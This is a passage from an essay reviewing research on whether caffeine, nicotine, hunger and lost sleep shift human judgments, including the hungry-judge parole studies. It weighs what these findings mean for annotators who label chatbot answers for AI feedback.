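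The missing baseline also makes the state shift, δ, ambiguous. Suppose a regular drinker prefers the warm answer to the panicking user with probability 0.73 after coffee and 0.65 on a morning without it. The difference of 0.08 is a drop caused by withdrawal if the morning with coffee is the baseline, or a rise caused by caffeine if the morning without it is. Measuring the two probabilities doesn't settle which one contains the error.

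A developer who accepted only annotators who said they'd had no caffeine that day would get a mix of people who rarely have caffeine and feel normal, and regular users with withdrawal headaches. Because caffeine use is so common, the second group could become the larger one if enough people skipped their morning coffee to qualify.

### Would weeks of abstinence supply a baseline?

One reply, supported by good evidence, is that the baseline does exist but takes longer than a night to reach. Rogers and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment by Richardson and colleagues, who randomly assigned regular caffeine consumers to short or long abstinence. Those who abstained briefly were unusually sleepy in the morning, while those who abstained for longer were no sleepier than people who had little caffeine to begin with. In 2009, Sigmon and colleagues found the same pattern for tiredness in the afternoon.

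The random assignment matters because people who are naturally sleepy in the morning might be more likely to take up coffee, so comparing drinkers with non-drinkers can't show that the habit caused the sleepiness. If natural sleepiness were the whole explanation, the drinkers would still have been sleepy after a long abstinence.

Studies of brain activity broadly agree. According to *The Caffeinated Brain Part 3*, a 2026 review, several days without caffeine increased slow brain rhythms in habitual users, and several of these changes moved back toward normal when the users resumed. One study in the review found few lasting benefits from long-term caffeine use. But Pitsikas and colleagues cite research linking habitual coffee drinking to differences in the brain and the gut, and it's unclear how many of these would disappear after a few weeks without coffee.

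Withdrawal does end, so a long abstinence would be useful in an experiment. A few dozen volunteers could judge the same pairs of outputs before they stopped caffeine, during withdrawal and some weeks later, which would show how much their judgments shift and whether the shift lasts. Requiring abstinence for employment would be absurd, because the developer would have to wait weeks for each worker, discard whatever they did during the worst days, test them for relapses, and accept that most people would refuse.

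The more basic difficulty is that judgments made after long abstinence aren't obviously the ones that should count. Someone who has had coffee every morning for twenty years makes nearly all their decisions with caffeine in their body, including decisions about what they want from a chatbot. After six weeks without it, they would be free of the drug and of withdrawal, but in a condition they otherwise never experience. If they then preferred blunter answers, it wouldn't follow that they had wanted blunter answers all along.

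Rogers and colleagues use low consumers on placebo as their benchmark and describe caffeine as returning regular drinkers to "normal". This benchmark is sensible for reaction time, because faster is better for everyone, but taste has no such standard. Some people would trust their judgment more when abstinent, for example someone who gave up coffee because it made them anxious and short-tempered. Others would say they are only themselves after the first cup. Both views are value judgments, and a longer period of abstinence doesn't help to choose between them.

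### Shopping, rating colleagues and gambling

None of the tests described so far asked people what they preferred. Biswas, Hartmann and colleagues (2023), in *Caffeine's Effects on Consumer Spending*, came closer by studying what people buy. In a French household goods store, they offered shoppers a free espresso at the entrance, caffeinated at some times of day and decaffeinated at others. In Spain, they randomly assigned volunteers to drink espresso or water and then asked them to spend two hours in a department store.

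According to Macmillan Learning's *Caffeine increases impulse purchases*, a guide for psychology teachers, the French shoppers spent an average of €27.48 after caffeine and €14.82 after decaf, an increase of about 85%. The Spanish volunteers spent €69.91 after espresso and €39.63 after water, an increase of about 76%. The University of South Florida's *Tight budgeters beware* puts the overall increase across three store experiments at about 50%, which suggests a smaller effect in the third.

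There are good reasons to doubt the size of these effects. Macmillan Learning points out that the French shoppers knew whether their coffee contained caffeine, and that the drink on offer depended on the time of day, so the two groups may have included different kinds of customer. In Spain, marketing students earned course credit by recruiting their own friends and relatives, and could have told them what the researchers hoped to find. Comparing espresso with water also doesn't separate the effect of caffeine from the effect of being treated to a coffee. No independent team seems to have repeated the experiments. Caffeine plausibly makes people spend somewhat more, but if an espresso nearly doubled spending, shopkeepers would probably have noticed.

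Relief from withdrawal may not explain the result. Biswas and colleagues report in *Caffeinated Consumers*, a summary of their own research, that the effect held for people who drank up to about 2.17 cups a day and was weaker in those who drank more. If caffeine worked by relieving withdrawal, the heaviest drinkers should respond most, unless they'd already had coffee that day. The weaker response looks more like tolerance to a direct effect.

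The kind of purchase is more relevant to AI feedback than the total. Caffeinated shoppers in the third store bought more scented candles and fragrances, but about the same amount of kitchen utensils and storage baskets. The researchers also asked 200 business students to choose from a list of 66 products. Those who had drunk caffeinated coffee chose more indulgent items, such as a massager, while those who'd had decaf leaned toward practical ones, such as a notebook. If the same happened with chatbot answers, caffeine might lead raters to favour entertaining answers over plain, useful ones. That would bias their ratings rather than just add noise, but this is speculative and nobody appears to have tested it.

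Caffeine can also change what people do without changing what they say they like. In the randomised trial *Caffeine increases sugar-sweetened beverage consumption in a free-living population*, people given a caffeinated soft drink drank more of it over 28 days than people given a caffeine-free one, yet the two groups liked their drinks equally. A developer who learned from how often people used a product could therefore pick up an effect that was absent from their ratings. The comparison with chatbots is loose, though, because the caffeine in the trial was in the drink itself and rewarded people for drinking it, whereas chatbot users get their caffeine from something else.

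Caffeine may also make people more generous judges. In *Coffee with co-workers*, Unnava, Singh and Unnava (2018) ran two experiments in which a total of 134 students discussed the Occupy movement in small groups for 15 minutes. In the first, some groups drank coffee before the discussion and others afterwards. In the second, every group drank coffee beforehand, but some had decaf. Students who'd had caffeine before the discussion rated themselves and their groups more highly. In the second experiment, they were also more willing to work with the same people again, and their recorded discussions contained more statements relevant to the topic.

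Withdrawal may explain the difference in ratings. Dolan (2018), in *Coffee can help people have a more favorable view of their colleagues*, quotes Vasu Unnava's warning that the students were regular coffee drinkers who had gone without for a few hours. Caffeine might have raised one group's ratings, or withdrawal might have lowered the other's. The students also largely agreed with one another about the topic, so the experiments don't show whether caffeine would make people kinder to someone they disagreed with.

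It is also unclear how far the higher ratings were deserved. If caffeinated groups did stay on topic more, their members were right to rate the discussion more highly. Unnava and colleagues attribute the ratings to greater alertness. The psychologist Nadira Faber, who puts the dose at about 270 mg, suspects that caffeine put people in a better and more sociable mood, in which case the higher ratings would not be good evidence of a better discussion.

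This kind of generosity would affect some forms of AI feedback much more than others. If caffeine makes both answers in a pair seem better by the same amount, the preference label doesn't change. But thumbs-up ratings could rise, because users give them to one answer at a time. If people ask work questions in the morning after coffee and personal questions late in the evening, the answers to work questions could get more thumbs-ups without being any better.

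Not every experiment on choice has found an effect. In *Limited change in adolescent value-based risk choices following acute sleep restriction*, Lane, Capdevila and colleagues (2026) gave 41 adolescents caffeine one week and a placebo the other, without telling them which was which. The dose was 2 mg per kilogram of body weight, or 120 mg for someone weighing 60 kg. The participants then chose between pairs of options, such as a safe sum and a gamble, with the odds and prizes shown. Among those who had slept well, 52.8% chose the gamble over a safe option after caffeine and 51.5% after placebo.

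This result is some evidence against a large effect on deliberate choices, and the experiment was better designed than the shopping studies. But the estimate is compatible with anything from about 4 percentage points fewer gambles to 7 points more, so the experiment could have missed a 3-point shift, which would be enough to affect a reward model. Lane and colleagues also caution that their task may not be sensitive to caffeine.

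### Is a more persuadable reader a worse judge?

Persuasion is the hardest case to classify. In two early experiments, volunteers drank orange juice containing either no caffeine or 3.5 mg per kilogram of body weight (245 mg for a 70 kg person). They then read a message opposing voluntary euthanasia, which contradicted their own views. Those who'd had caffeine agreed with the message more. Their views on abortion, a related issue the message didn't mention, also shifted more.

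The second experiment varied the quality of the arguments, a standard way to test whether people are thinking about what they read. Strong arguments should persuade a careful reader more than weak ones, while an inattentive reader may hardly notice the difference. Readers showed signs of weighing the arguments both with and without caffeine, and more so with it.

Martin, Hamilton and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of caffeine on persuasion and attitude change*, then tested whether the effect depended on attention. They used the same dose and varied how well people could concentrate on the message, in one experiment by adding a distracting task. When people were distracted, the message didn't change their attitudes, with or without caffeine. When they could concentrate, those who'd had caffeine changed their attitudes more. In one experiment, their new attitudes also held up better against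 an opposing message.

This looks like better judgment in several respects. The effect appeared only when people could follow the reasoning. If caffeine made people gullible, it should have worked at least as well on distracted readers, who are less able to spot flaws in an argument. A changed opinion that survives a counterargument also seems more like a considered view than a passing mood.

One reason to call the effect distortion is that the readers saw only one side. Martin and colleagues found that caffeine worked through "message-congruent thinking", or thoughts that agreed with the message. A careful reader of a one-sided text ought to think of objections too, especially when the text contradicts what they already believe. Resistance to a later counterargument might then be stubbornness. The shift on abortion is also ambiguous, since people may have applied a principle consistently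 or extended an argument beyond what it supports.

If caffeine widens the gap between the effects of strong and weak arguments, that alone doesn't show that people are judging better. Suppose that, without caffeine, a weak message moves readers by one point on an attitude scale and a strong one moves them by two. If caffeine raises the strong message's effect to three points and leaves the weak one's unchanged, it has made readers more responsive to good reasons. If it raises the effects to two and four points, readers respond more to good reasons but are also moved more by bad ones. The gap grows from one point to two in both cases. To tell whether judgment has improved, one would also need to know how far a weak argument ought to move readers, which testing caffeine can't establish.

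For AI feedback, the format of the task may matter more than caffeine. When someone compares two answers, they have an alternative to each, and closer attention should help them notice which one has the better reasons. Someone rating a single confident answer is in much the same position as the volunteers who read about euthanasia, and if the answer is well argued but wrong, paying closer attention may make them more likely to be misled.

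## Does nicotine change judgments?

Nicotine makes people slightly faster and more attentive, even when they are not in withdrawal. There is only weak evidence that it changes what they like, and going without it most plausibly affects choices about cigarettes. How recently a smoker has had nicotine may therefore matter for a few of their judgments and hardly at all for the rest, so a rule that accepts or rejects all of a person's judgments is an awkward fit.

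### A smoker's working day

Unlike caffeine, which blocks a receptor, nicotine activates receptors for acetylcholine, a signalling chemical involved in attention. Nerve cells then release more acetylcholine, dopamine and serotonin (Heishman, Kleykamp and Singleton, 2010, *Meta-analysis of the acute effects of nicotine and smoking on human performance*).

Nicotine also leaves the body sooner than caffeine. Its half-life is about two hours, although *The Physicochemical Principles Governing Nicotine Delivery from Oral Nicotine Pouches* notes that this varies a good deal between people. The average daily smoker in the US smokes a cigarette about every 70 waking minutes, so roughly a third of the nicotine in their body is gone by the next one. After four hours without a cigarette, a quarter remains, and after eight hours, about 6%.

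*Clinical Effects of Cigarette Smoking* reports that dependent smokers feel the urge to smoke when their blood nicotine is low. They can therefore go from satisfied to craving and back several times in a working day.

Smokers can crave a cigarette without thinking any worse. *Chronic Cigarette Smoking*, a 2010 review, reports that withdrawal starts to affect thinking 8 to 12 hours after the last dose, probably because smokers keep their blood nicotine fairly high while they are awake. But Heishman and colleagues cite experiments in which performance fell after only 30 minutes to two hours. The usual gap between cigarettes probably causes a good deal of craving and at most a slight impairment. The impairment is probably worse before the first cigarette of the morning or late in a shift without breaks. A developer who banned nicotine during an eight-hour shift would cause the same problem late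 in the shift.

Blood nicotine rises and falls differently with vapes and pouches than with cigarettes. *Randomized crossover clinical studies to assess abuse liability and nicotine pharmacokinetics* reports that it peaks about 5 minutes into a cigarette and then drops quickly, while with a pouch it peaks after about 35 minutes and declines gradually. *Influence of Different Nicotine Sources on Exercise-Driven Immune Responses* gives peak times of about 20 minutes for a pouch and 6 for an e-cigarette, which has a lower, flatter curve than a cigarette.

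Products also deliver different amounts of nicotine. In *Small pouches, but high nicotine doses*, a 30 mg pouch delivered more than a cigarette, but 6 mg and 20 mg pouches delivered less. *Disposable e-cigarettes and their nicotine delivery, usage pattern, and subjective effects* found higher peak nicotine levels from disposable e-cigarettes than from one with a refill pod. Pouch users can also keep a pouch in while they work, so they may have little craving during the day, while smokers have to wait for a break.

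### Attention and memory without withdrawal

Heishman and colleagues tried to avoid the problem of withdrawal relief, which affects much caffeine research. They pooled 41 double-blind, placebo-controlled studies from 1994 to 2008, covering 48 experiments. Of the experiments, 29 tested non-smokers and 19 tested smokers who had gone no more than two hours without tobacco.

The table gives the average effects in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean better or faster performance. An effect of 0.34 means the average person on nicotine does better than about 63% of people on placebo.

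| Task | Accuracy | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Staying alert for a target | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Directing attention to a target | 0.13 (unclear) | 0.30 |
| Recall within three minutes | 0.44 | no estimate |
| Recall after ten minutes or more | 0.17 (unclear) | no estimate |
| Working memory | −0.11 (unclear) | 0.34 |

"Unclear" means that the result is compatible with no effect. Nicotine also improved fine movements, such as finger tapping, by 0.16. Heishman and colleagues found no significant difference between smokers and non-smokers where they could compare them. Non-smokers got faster on both the alertness and the working-memory tests, which relief from withdrawal can't explain.

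The true effects are probably somewhat smaller. Eleven of the studies tried several doses, and Heishman and colleagues used whichever dose had the largest effect in either direction. The experiments were also small, with a median of 19 people.

In two of the working-memory experiments, both on non-smokers, nicotine made people much faster at recalling digits (effect sizes of 0.88 and 1.05) but much less accurate (0.72 and 1.07), possibly because they answered too soon. Other experiments found that nicotine improved accuracy. Still, an annotator who finishes more comparisons per hour after a cigarette may not be doing them any better.

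Later findings are similar. *Effects of transdermal nicotine delivery on cognitive outcomes*, a meta-analysis by Majdi and colleagues, covered 31 publications on nicotine patches in healthy non-smokers. The patches improved attention but not memory, according to *Nicotine and its derivatives in disorders of cognition*.

*Nicotine and Cognition in Cognitively Normal Older Adults* describes an experiment in which Niemegeers and colleagues gave a nicotine nasal spray to younger and older adults. The spray had no average effect on the younger group, but it made the older group less accurate on two kinds of memory test. In both age groups, it seemed to help the people who had done worst on placebo, but it impaired those who had done best. Some of that pattern may be luck, because people who happen to do badly on placebo will tend to do better next time whatever they take.

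There is less evidence on vaping. Novak and Wang (2024), in *The effect of e-cigarettes on cognitive function*, found only seven experiments, most of them on regular smokers, and concluded that the immediate effect on these smokers appears minimal. In one of the seven, 22 men had worse working memory after vaping than after smoking a cigarette.

Going without tobacco may also make people's confidence match their performance less closely. A 2025 study by Soutschek, Engelmann and colleagues, listed in Tobacco in Australia's *Relevant news and research*, reports that deprivation impairs this match, called metacognitive accuracy. That would matter when developers give more weight to labels that annotators feel sure about.

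Comparing two chatbot answers depends more on reasoning than on vigilance, and Heishman and colleagues found too few studies of reasoning to pool. The attention results suggest that an annotator on nicotine might miss fewer errors late in a dull shift, but they don't show whether nicotine would change which answer the annotator prefers.

### Are smokers impatient, or only deprived ones?

Researchers have studied one kind of preference in some detail, namely how people trade a reward now against a larger one later. Delay discounting is how steeply a person devalues later rewards. A common formula is

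V = A / (1 + kD),

where A is the amount, D the delay, V what the delayed reward is worth to the person now, and k their rate of discounting. Suppose someone can have $70 today or $100 in 30 days. If k is 0.01 per day, the later sum is worth 100 / 1.3, or about $77, and they wait. If k is 0.02, it is worth 100 / 1.6, or $62.50, and they take the $70.

Smokers discount future money more steeply than non-smokers. A meta-analysis by MacKillop and colleagues, cited in *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?*, found an average gap of 0.57 standard deviations. If both groups follow bell curves of the same width, they overlap a great deal, and a randomly chosen smoker is more impatient than a randomly chosen non-smoker about 66% of the time.

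This may not be an effect of nicotine, or of needing a cigarette. To test whether needing a cigarette matters, researchers compare the same smokers when they are deprived of nicotine and when they are not. Downey, Haynes and colleagues (2022), in *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting*, reviewed 11 human experiments on nicotine deprivation, all but one of which made this comparison within the same people. In only four experiments did the researchers conclude that deprivation made people more impatient, and in two of those they found the effect only in one group or on one task. Downey and colleagues calculated 17 effects, of which 15 were compatible with zero. They conclude that the effect is "probably small at most".

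Two experiments found sizeable increases in impatience, of 0.42 and 0.64 standard deviations, when deprived smokers chose between imaginary sums with delays of up to 10 or 25 years. But one of them also gave smokers a chance of actually receiving the money, with delays of up to six months, and deprivation made no difference to those choices. Neither of the other two experiments with potentially real money found a change. The real sums were small, so it is hard to tell whether the results differed because the money was real or because there was less of it. Longer abstinence didn't increase impatience either. In one experiment, 61 smokers who were trying to quit became, if anything, slightly more patient over four weeks.

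Nicotine itself doesn't seem to explain why smokers discount later rewards more steeply than non-smokers. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* cites an experiment in which nicotine had no effect on non-smokers' choices between sooner and later rewards. Most of the gap is therefore probably a lasting difference between the people. Impatient people may be more likely to take up smoking, or years of smoking may make people impatient. Heavier smokers discount more steeply than occasional ones, which is consistent with either explanation.

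The distinction matters here because an exclusion line concerns a person's state. Suppose a chatbot user asks whether to spend a bonus on a holiday or on paying down a loan. Smokers who label the answers might favour the holiday somewhat more often. If their impatience is a stable trait, they will favour it both just after a cigarette and three hours later. Discarding their labels would remove a kind of person from the data, and the system would learn to recommend more patience than the public has. Perhaps it should, but a developer who wants that ought to defend it as a view about money, not present it as a check on who is fit to work.

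### Faces, films and music

Very few experiments have tested whether nicotine changes what people like. In *Effects of acute nicotine administration on ratings of attractiveness of facial cues* (2009), smokers had either a normal cigarette or one without nicotine and then rated 40 faces. Those who had nicotine gave higher ratings, though their reported mood was no different. All the participants had gone 24 hours without smoking beforehand, so the difference may only reflect relief from withdrawal.

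A follow-up, *Effects of acute nicotine and alcohol on the rating of attractiveness* (2012), tested nicotine alongside alcohol in 96 light smokers. The researchers randomly gave them a cigarette with or without nicotine and a drink with or without alcohol, then asked them to rate faces and landscapes. Alcohol raised the ratings. Nicotine seemed to raise them too, but the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057, against 0.031 for alcohol). People who had both gave the highest ratings.

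The two p-values are too close to show that alcohol had the larger effect. If both drugs do make people more generous, generosity alone can't explain why most people would discard the drinker's ratings and keep the smoker's. They must have another reason, such as alcohol's effects on reasoning and self-control.

Nicotine may strengthen both pleasant and unpleasant reactions. In *Effects of nicotine and alcohol on affective responses*, nicotine made abstaining smokers report more happiness after happy film clips and more sadness after sad ones. A reader who reacts more strongly might also see a bigger difference between a moving story and a flat one. That could change preference labels, but nobody seems to have tested this with writing.

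*Acute Effects of Nicotine on Non-Drug-Related Reward in Smokers and Non-Smokers* (Rycroft, Kimber and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that nicotine's effects aren't only due to relieving withdrawal. The researchers gave 30 smokers and 31 non-smokers a mouth spray with or without nicotine. The participants then clicked on pictures of trees to find apples. Each apple earned them 30 seconds of music they had chosen and took 50% more clicks to find than the last, and they could quit whenever they liked. Non-smokers who'd had nicotine kept going longest when there was music to earn. Smokers showed no such effect, perhaps because the dose was too low for them.

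The experiment has weaknesses. The experimenter knew which spray was which, participants found the nicotine spray more unpleasant, and the result for time was barely statistically significant. The experiment also measured how long people would work for music, but not how much they liked it.

There is almost no evidence on whether nicotine changes social or moral judgment. *Aberrant neural computation of social controllability in nicotine-dependent humans* notes how little is known about dependent users' social thinking. In *Acute nicotine improves social decision-making* (2013), Quisenaerts, Morrens and colleagues used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Nicotine changed the decisions of non-smokers but not of smokers. The result is weak evidence about other people because all the players had schizophrenia.

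No experiment seems to have tested whether nicotine changes healthy people's moral judgments. Reaction times can't show this, since someone may notice a flashing letter sooner and still hold the same view of whether a lie was justified.

### When the question is about cigarettes

Nicotine deprivation could change a person's view of one thing without changing their patience or taste. An experiment by Mitchell, which Downey and colleagues describe, suggests this. Eleven smokers went 24 hours without nicotine and then had to stay in the laboratory for several more hours, where they could smoke only the cigarettes they earned by their choices. When deprived, they were more willing to choose cigarettes now over money later, but their choices between sums of money did not change. The simplest reading is that cigarettes had become more valuable to them and they had not become more impatient.

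*The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research* describes a study with a similar result in vapers. Going 16 hours without nicotine made them more inclined to choose a small amount of vaping liquid soon over a larger sum of money later.

Other results fit this pattern less well. In one experiment, 24 hours of deprivation made smokers more impatient about money but not about cigarettes. In another, deprived smokers wanted immediate cigarettes less than before, probably because the researchers were paying them to abstain for days. So craving doesn't affect everyone's choices about cigarettes in the same way, and a smoker's plans seem to matter too. An effect limited to one topic is plausible, but the evidence comes from small samples and from choices about smoking, not judgments of advice.

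Suppose a smoker who last had a cigarette five hours ago judges two pairs of chatbot answers. One pair is two poems about the sea, and the other is two replies to someone who wants to quit smoking. The first reply says to throw the packet away now, and the second suggests cutting down from next week. Craving is an obvious reason for the smoker to prefer the advice to cut down, but not to prefer either poem. The state shift, δ, might be close to zero for the poems and 0.15 for the advice, even if the smoker judges both pairs within a few minutes. It therefore makes little sense to ask how distorted a smoker's judgment is without specifying the question they are answering.

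Excluding everyone who uses tobacco would mostly discard labels that have nothing to do with smoking. Suppose 1,000 people each judge 100 pairs, one of which concerns smoking. At the American rate of 18.8% for tobacco use, excluding users discards 18,800 labels, of which only 188 are about smoking. Even fewer came from someone who was craving nicotine at the time. The body turns most nicotine into cotinine, which has a half-life of 12 to 20 hours, according to *Cotinine*. A cotinine test can therefore identify a smoker but can't show whether they need a cigarette now.

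Setting aside only judgments related to smoking would waste far fewer labels, but someone would have to decide which topics count. Advice on quitting clearly does, and advice on coping with stress, avoiding weight gain or getting through a long flight might, because a smoker could have cigarettes in mind.

Excluding current nicotine users would also do the most damage to feedback on advice about quitting, where the exclusion seems easiest to justify. The remaining raters would be people who have never smoked or felt the craving, and former smokers, who remember it but may favour whatever worked for them. A smoker who has failed to quit five times probably knows more about which advice is useless, even if they are badly placed to judge it five hours after their last cigarette. None of these experiments can settle whether their wish to quit should then have more authority than their craving.

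## Do hunger and lost sleep change judgments?

Hunger changes people's choices about food and perhaps, slightly, about money, but there is little good evidence that it changes judgments in general. Lost sleep has larger effects, and researchers have measured them much better. The effects build up over consecutive short nights, and on some tests a long day awake impairs people as much as a few drinks. Many tired people don't notice how impaired they are. It is less certain how often tiredness changes a person's answer rather than just slowing it.

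### Parole rulings before and after a meal

The best-known evidence about hunger comes from Israeli parole boards. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges made over 50 days. Most of the prisoners were asking for parole, and the rest wanted to change its terms or the conditions of their imprisonment. A judge heard about 23 cases a day, spent around six minutes on each, and stopped twice to eat, for a sandwich and fruit in the late morning and for lunch.

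Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of the day. The rate fell to nearly zero by the end of the first session, then returned to about 65% after the snack and again after lunch. The pattern remained when the researchers adjusted for the seriousness of the crime, the time served, previous imprisonment and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation programme to go to. All eight judges were more generous at the beginning of a session than at the end.

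Danziger and colleagues suggested that making one decision after another tires judges, who then take the easier option of leaving things as they are. Refusing did seem easier, since favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2, and the written verdicts for favourable rulings were nearly twice as long.

This study would be poor evidence about hunger even if nobody disputed the pattern, although people usually retell it as a study of hunger. A meal break gives a judge rest and perhaps a better mood as well as food. If hunger were the cause, the time since the last break ought to predict refusals at least as well as the number of cases heard. In an analysis that included both, only the number of cases had a clear effect. The two rise together, so the data can't separate their effects well, but the result fits tiredness from deciding better than it fits hunger.

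### Was the order of the cases random?

The comparison works only if the cases heard just before a break were as strong as those heard just after one. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, argued that they were not. They examined the original data, added 227 decisions from 12 more hearing days, and interviewed lawyers, a parole judge and other people involved in the hearings. They found that boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before stopping, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. In their data, about a third of prisoners had no lawyer, and these prisoners succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with a lawyer.

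This is a serious objection, but the figures don't account for the whole drop. Even if every session had opened with only represented prisoners and closed with only unrepresented ones, the success rate would have fallen from 35% to 15%, a third of the fall the original study reported. *Reply to Weinshall-Margel and Shapard* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) reports that the decline remained after accounting for legal representation, and that too few prisoners shared a lawyer for this to explain the jump after each break.

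Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, notes that the reply did not report whether the decline was still as steep, and proposes scheduling as a further explanation. Glöckner simulated a judge who is never hungry, tired or biased but prefers not to start a case that would run into the break. The judge faced 10,000 cases in random order, 36% of which deserved a favourable ruling. Favourable cases took longer on average, as in the real data, and a session could last up to an hour. If the next case would have gone over the hour, the judge took the break and heard that case first afterwards.

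Suppose five minutes remain and 1,000 cases could come next. Of these, 360 deserve a favourable ruling, but only 12% of them, about 43, are short enough to fit. Of the 640 that deserve a refusal, 46%, about 294, would fit. So only about 13% of the cases that fit would end in a favourable ruling, even though the judge applies the same standard all day. The longer favourable cases then move to the start of the next session and raise the rate of favourable rulings there.

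This explanation requires judges to estimate how long a case will take before they start it, perhaps from the amount of paperwork. Danziger and colleagues say that the judges knew no details of upcoming cases. Glöckner reran the simulation with a judge who had no foresight and stopped only after running over time. The decline vanished, but it returned when Glöckner left out the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original analysis had, and let each ruling slightly resemble the one before. Leaving out the final cases removes more favourable rulings than unfavourable ones, because favourable rulings take longer and are more likely to run over.

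Glöckner estimates that scheduling could explain a fall of 15 to 45 percentage points, depending on how much the judges could foresee. That still leaves part of the original fall unexplained. The simulated rate also started at about 45% rather than 65%, and postponed cases can't easily explain why judges were so lenient first thing in the morning.

The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. Glöckner calculates that a fall from 65% to 5% is equivalent to 1.96 standard deviations. Danziger and colleagues had proposed mental depletion as the cause, but when 23 laboratories tested depletion on 2,142 people, they found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which is consistent with no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Impossibly hungry judges*, argues that the parole effect is too large to have a psychological cause.

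Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, found a smaller effect in 804 further rulings from the same parole system, dating from 2005, 2006 and 2008. The share of prisoners who got parole fell from 60% to around 30% over a session, about half the original fall. They included the final cases that the first study had left out, which may be one reason for the difference. They also analysed prisoners with and without lawyers separately and concluded that lawyers did not explain the decline. They tested several predictions of Glöckner's scheduling account and found little support for it as the main cause.

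This makes it more likely that something about the sequence of cases did affect the judges. But two of the original researchers took part and the rulings came from the same boards, so it is not an independent replication. In 2011, Danziger and colleagues wrote that the order of cases depended on when lawyers arrived, whereas Meier and colleagues cite officials as saying that the prison service set it at random. Meier and colleagues leave open whether hunger, tiredness or mood was the cause.

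Meier and colleagues could also compare the judgments with a later outcome, which AI developers usually can't do. Prisoners who got parole because their case happened to come early in a session were less likely to be back in prison by 2013. Each extra percentage point in the chance of parole reduced the chance of returning by about 0.6 percentage points. By that standard, the judges made better decisions when they were more lenient.

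Other courts don't show the same pattern. Meier and colleagues describe work by Plonsky and colleagues in which asylum judges were less likely to grant asylum to the day's first applicants than to later ones. Fasting is a more direct comparison. In *Ramadan fasting increases leniency in judges from Pakistan and India*, Mehmood, Seror and Chen (2023) analyzed about half a million cases, using differences in the length of the daily fast by season and court latitude. Muslim judges acquitted more defendants when the fast was longer, and higher courts reversed fewer of their decisions.

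Ramadan doesn't isolate the effect of hunger either. Fasting judges also go without water, coffee and cigarettes, sleep at different times, and are encouraged to think about mercy during the month. Hunger might make people harsher while the religious setting more than offsets this. But the study was far larger than the parole research, and its result is hard to reconcile with the popular belief that hunger makes judges harsher.

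### Hunger when the choice is not about food

Researchers can control what people eat in an experiment, but not in a courtroom. *A Meta-Analysis of Blood Glucose Effects on Human Decision Making* (Orquin and Kurzban, 2016) combined 42 studies and found that blood sugar had no uniform effect on decisions. People with low blood sugar would pay more and work harder when food was involved, but less when it wasn't. They were more impatient for food and somewhat more impatient for money. They also relied more on intuition, but only in decisions unrelated to food.

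The finding about intuition is the most relevant to AI feedback, because few preference labels concern food. A rater who relies on intuition might choose a plausible but wrong answer over a correct one. But the studies didn't involve chatbot answers, and many intuitive judgments are good, especially about tone.

Skrynka and Vincent (2019), in *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards*, tested the same people when they were hungry and when they had eaten. Hunger increased delay discounting for food, money and music, meaning that people devalued later rewards more steeply. According to the Psychonomic Society's *You are not yourself when you're hungry*, the effect was largest for food and about a quarter as large for the other rewards.

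An effect like that could show up in a few judgments. A hungry rater might be slightly more inclined to advise a chatbot user to spend a bonus on a holiday than to pay down a loan, and much more inclined to prefer a ten-minute recipe to a two-hour one. The figure of one quarter comes from a single experiment, so it's unclear how far to trust it. Downey and colleagues reviewed studies of food, sleep and nicotine deprivation and found inconsistent effects on impatience.

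Low blood sugar and hunger are different things. Orquin, Christensen and Lagerkvist asked 107 people to consume no calories for four hours, then gave them either Sprite or sugar-free Sprite without saying which (*A meta-analytical and experimental examination of blood glucose effects on decision making*, 2020). The sugar had no effect on how hungry people felt. Those who had the sugary drink rated their hunger at 3.4 on a scale from one to seven, and the others rated theirs at 3.3.

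The participants then said how much they would pay for snacks and toiletries, some of which carried a small risk of an allergic reaction. The sugar made no clear difference to the prices they gave or to how much the risk put them off. In a second experiment, people with low blood sugar took more gambles to win food and, to a lesser degree, other rewards. When Orquin and colleagues combined their results with earlier ones, they found that low blood sugar increased risk-taking about food but on average had no effect on other risk-taking, although the results varied between studies.

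They explain this with a rule from research on foraging animals. Suppose an animal needs ten berries to survive the night. One bush always gives eight berries, and another gives either sixteen or none. The second bush is the better choice, because the first guarantees starvation. A well-fed animal has no reason to take the risk. If people have inherited something like this rule, hunger should make them take more risks with food without changing their other choices, which is roughly what the experiments found.

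Many of these experiments changed only blood sugar, but asking annotators whether they are hungry measures how hungry they feel. Someone can feel hungry with normal blood sugar, or have a sweet drink and still feel just as hungry. So even if blood sugar reliably affected judgments, a developer who asked about hunger wouldn't know which annotators to worry about.

Missing a meal also seems to have little effect on how well people think. Bamberg and Moreau note in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Temporary Calorie Restriction on Cognitive Performance* that earlier studies disagreed about whether skipping breakfast does harm. In their full analysis, published in 2025, they combined 71 studies of about 3,500 people and found almost no difference between people who had fasted and people who had eaten. Those who had fasted did somewhat worse after more than 12 hours without food, and in tasks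 that involved food.

The person who preferred the blunt answer after missing lunch on Tuesday may therefore just have felt differently that day. Hunger makes some people irritable, and an irritable reader may have less patience for a sympathetic opening paragraph, though nobody seems to have tested this. For most pairs of chatbot answers, the best guess is that the state shift, δ, is close to zero.

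### Two weeks of short nights

Sleep researchers have deprived people of different amounts of sleep and measured the effects as the loss builds up, while hunger researchers mostly haven't run comparable experiments. *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness* (Van Dongen, 2003) describes the standard experiment. The researchers assigned healthy adults to spend four, six or eight hours in bed each night for two weeks, and had another group stay awake for three days. All 48 participants lived in the laboratory, where staff could make sure that they didn't nap or drink coffee. Several earlier studies that found little harm from short nights had let participants go home.

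Every two hours during the day, the participants took tests of attention, working memory and mental arithmetic. In the attention test, they pressed a button whenever a signal appeared, and taking longer than half a second counted as a lapse. In the four-hour and six-hour groups, lapses kept increasing until the end of the two weeks.

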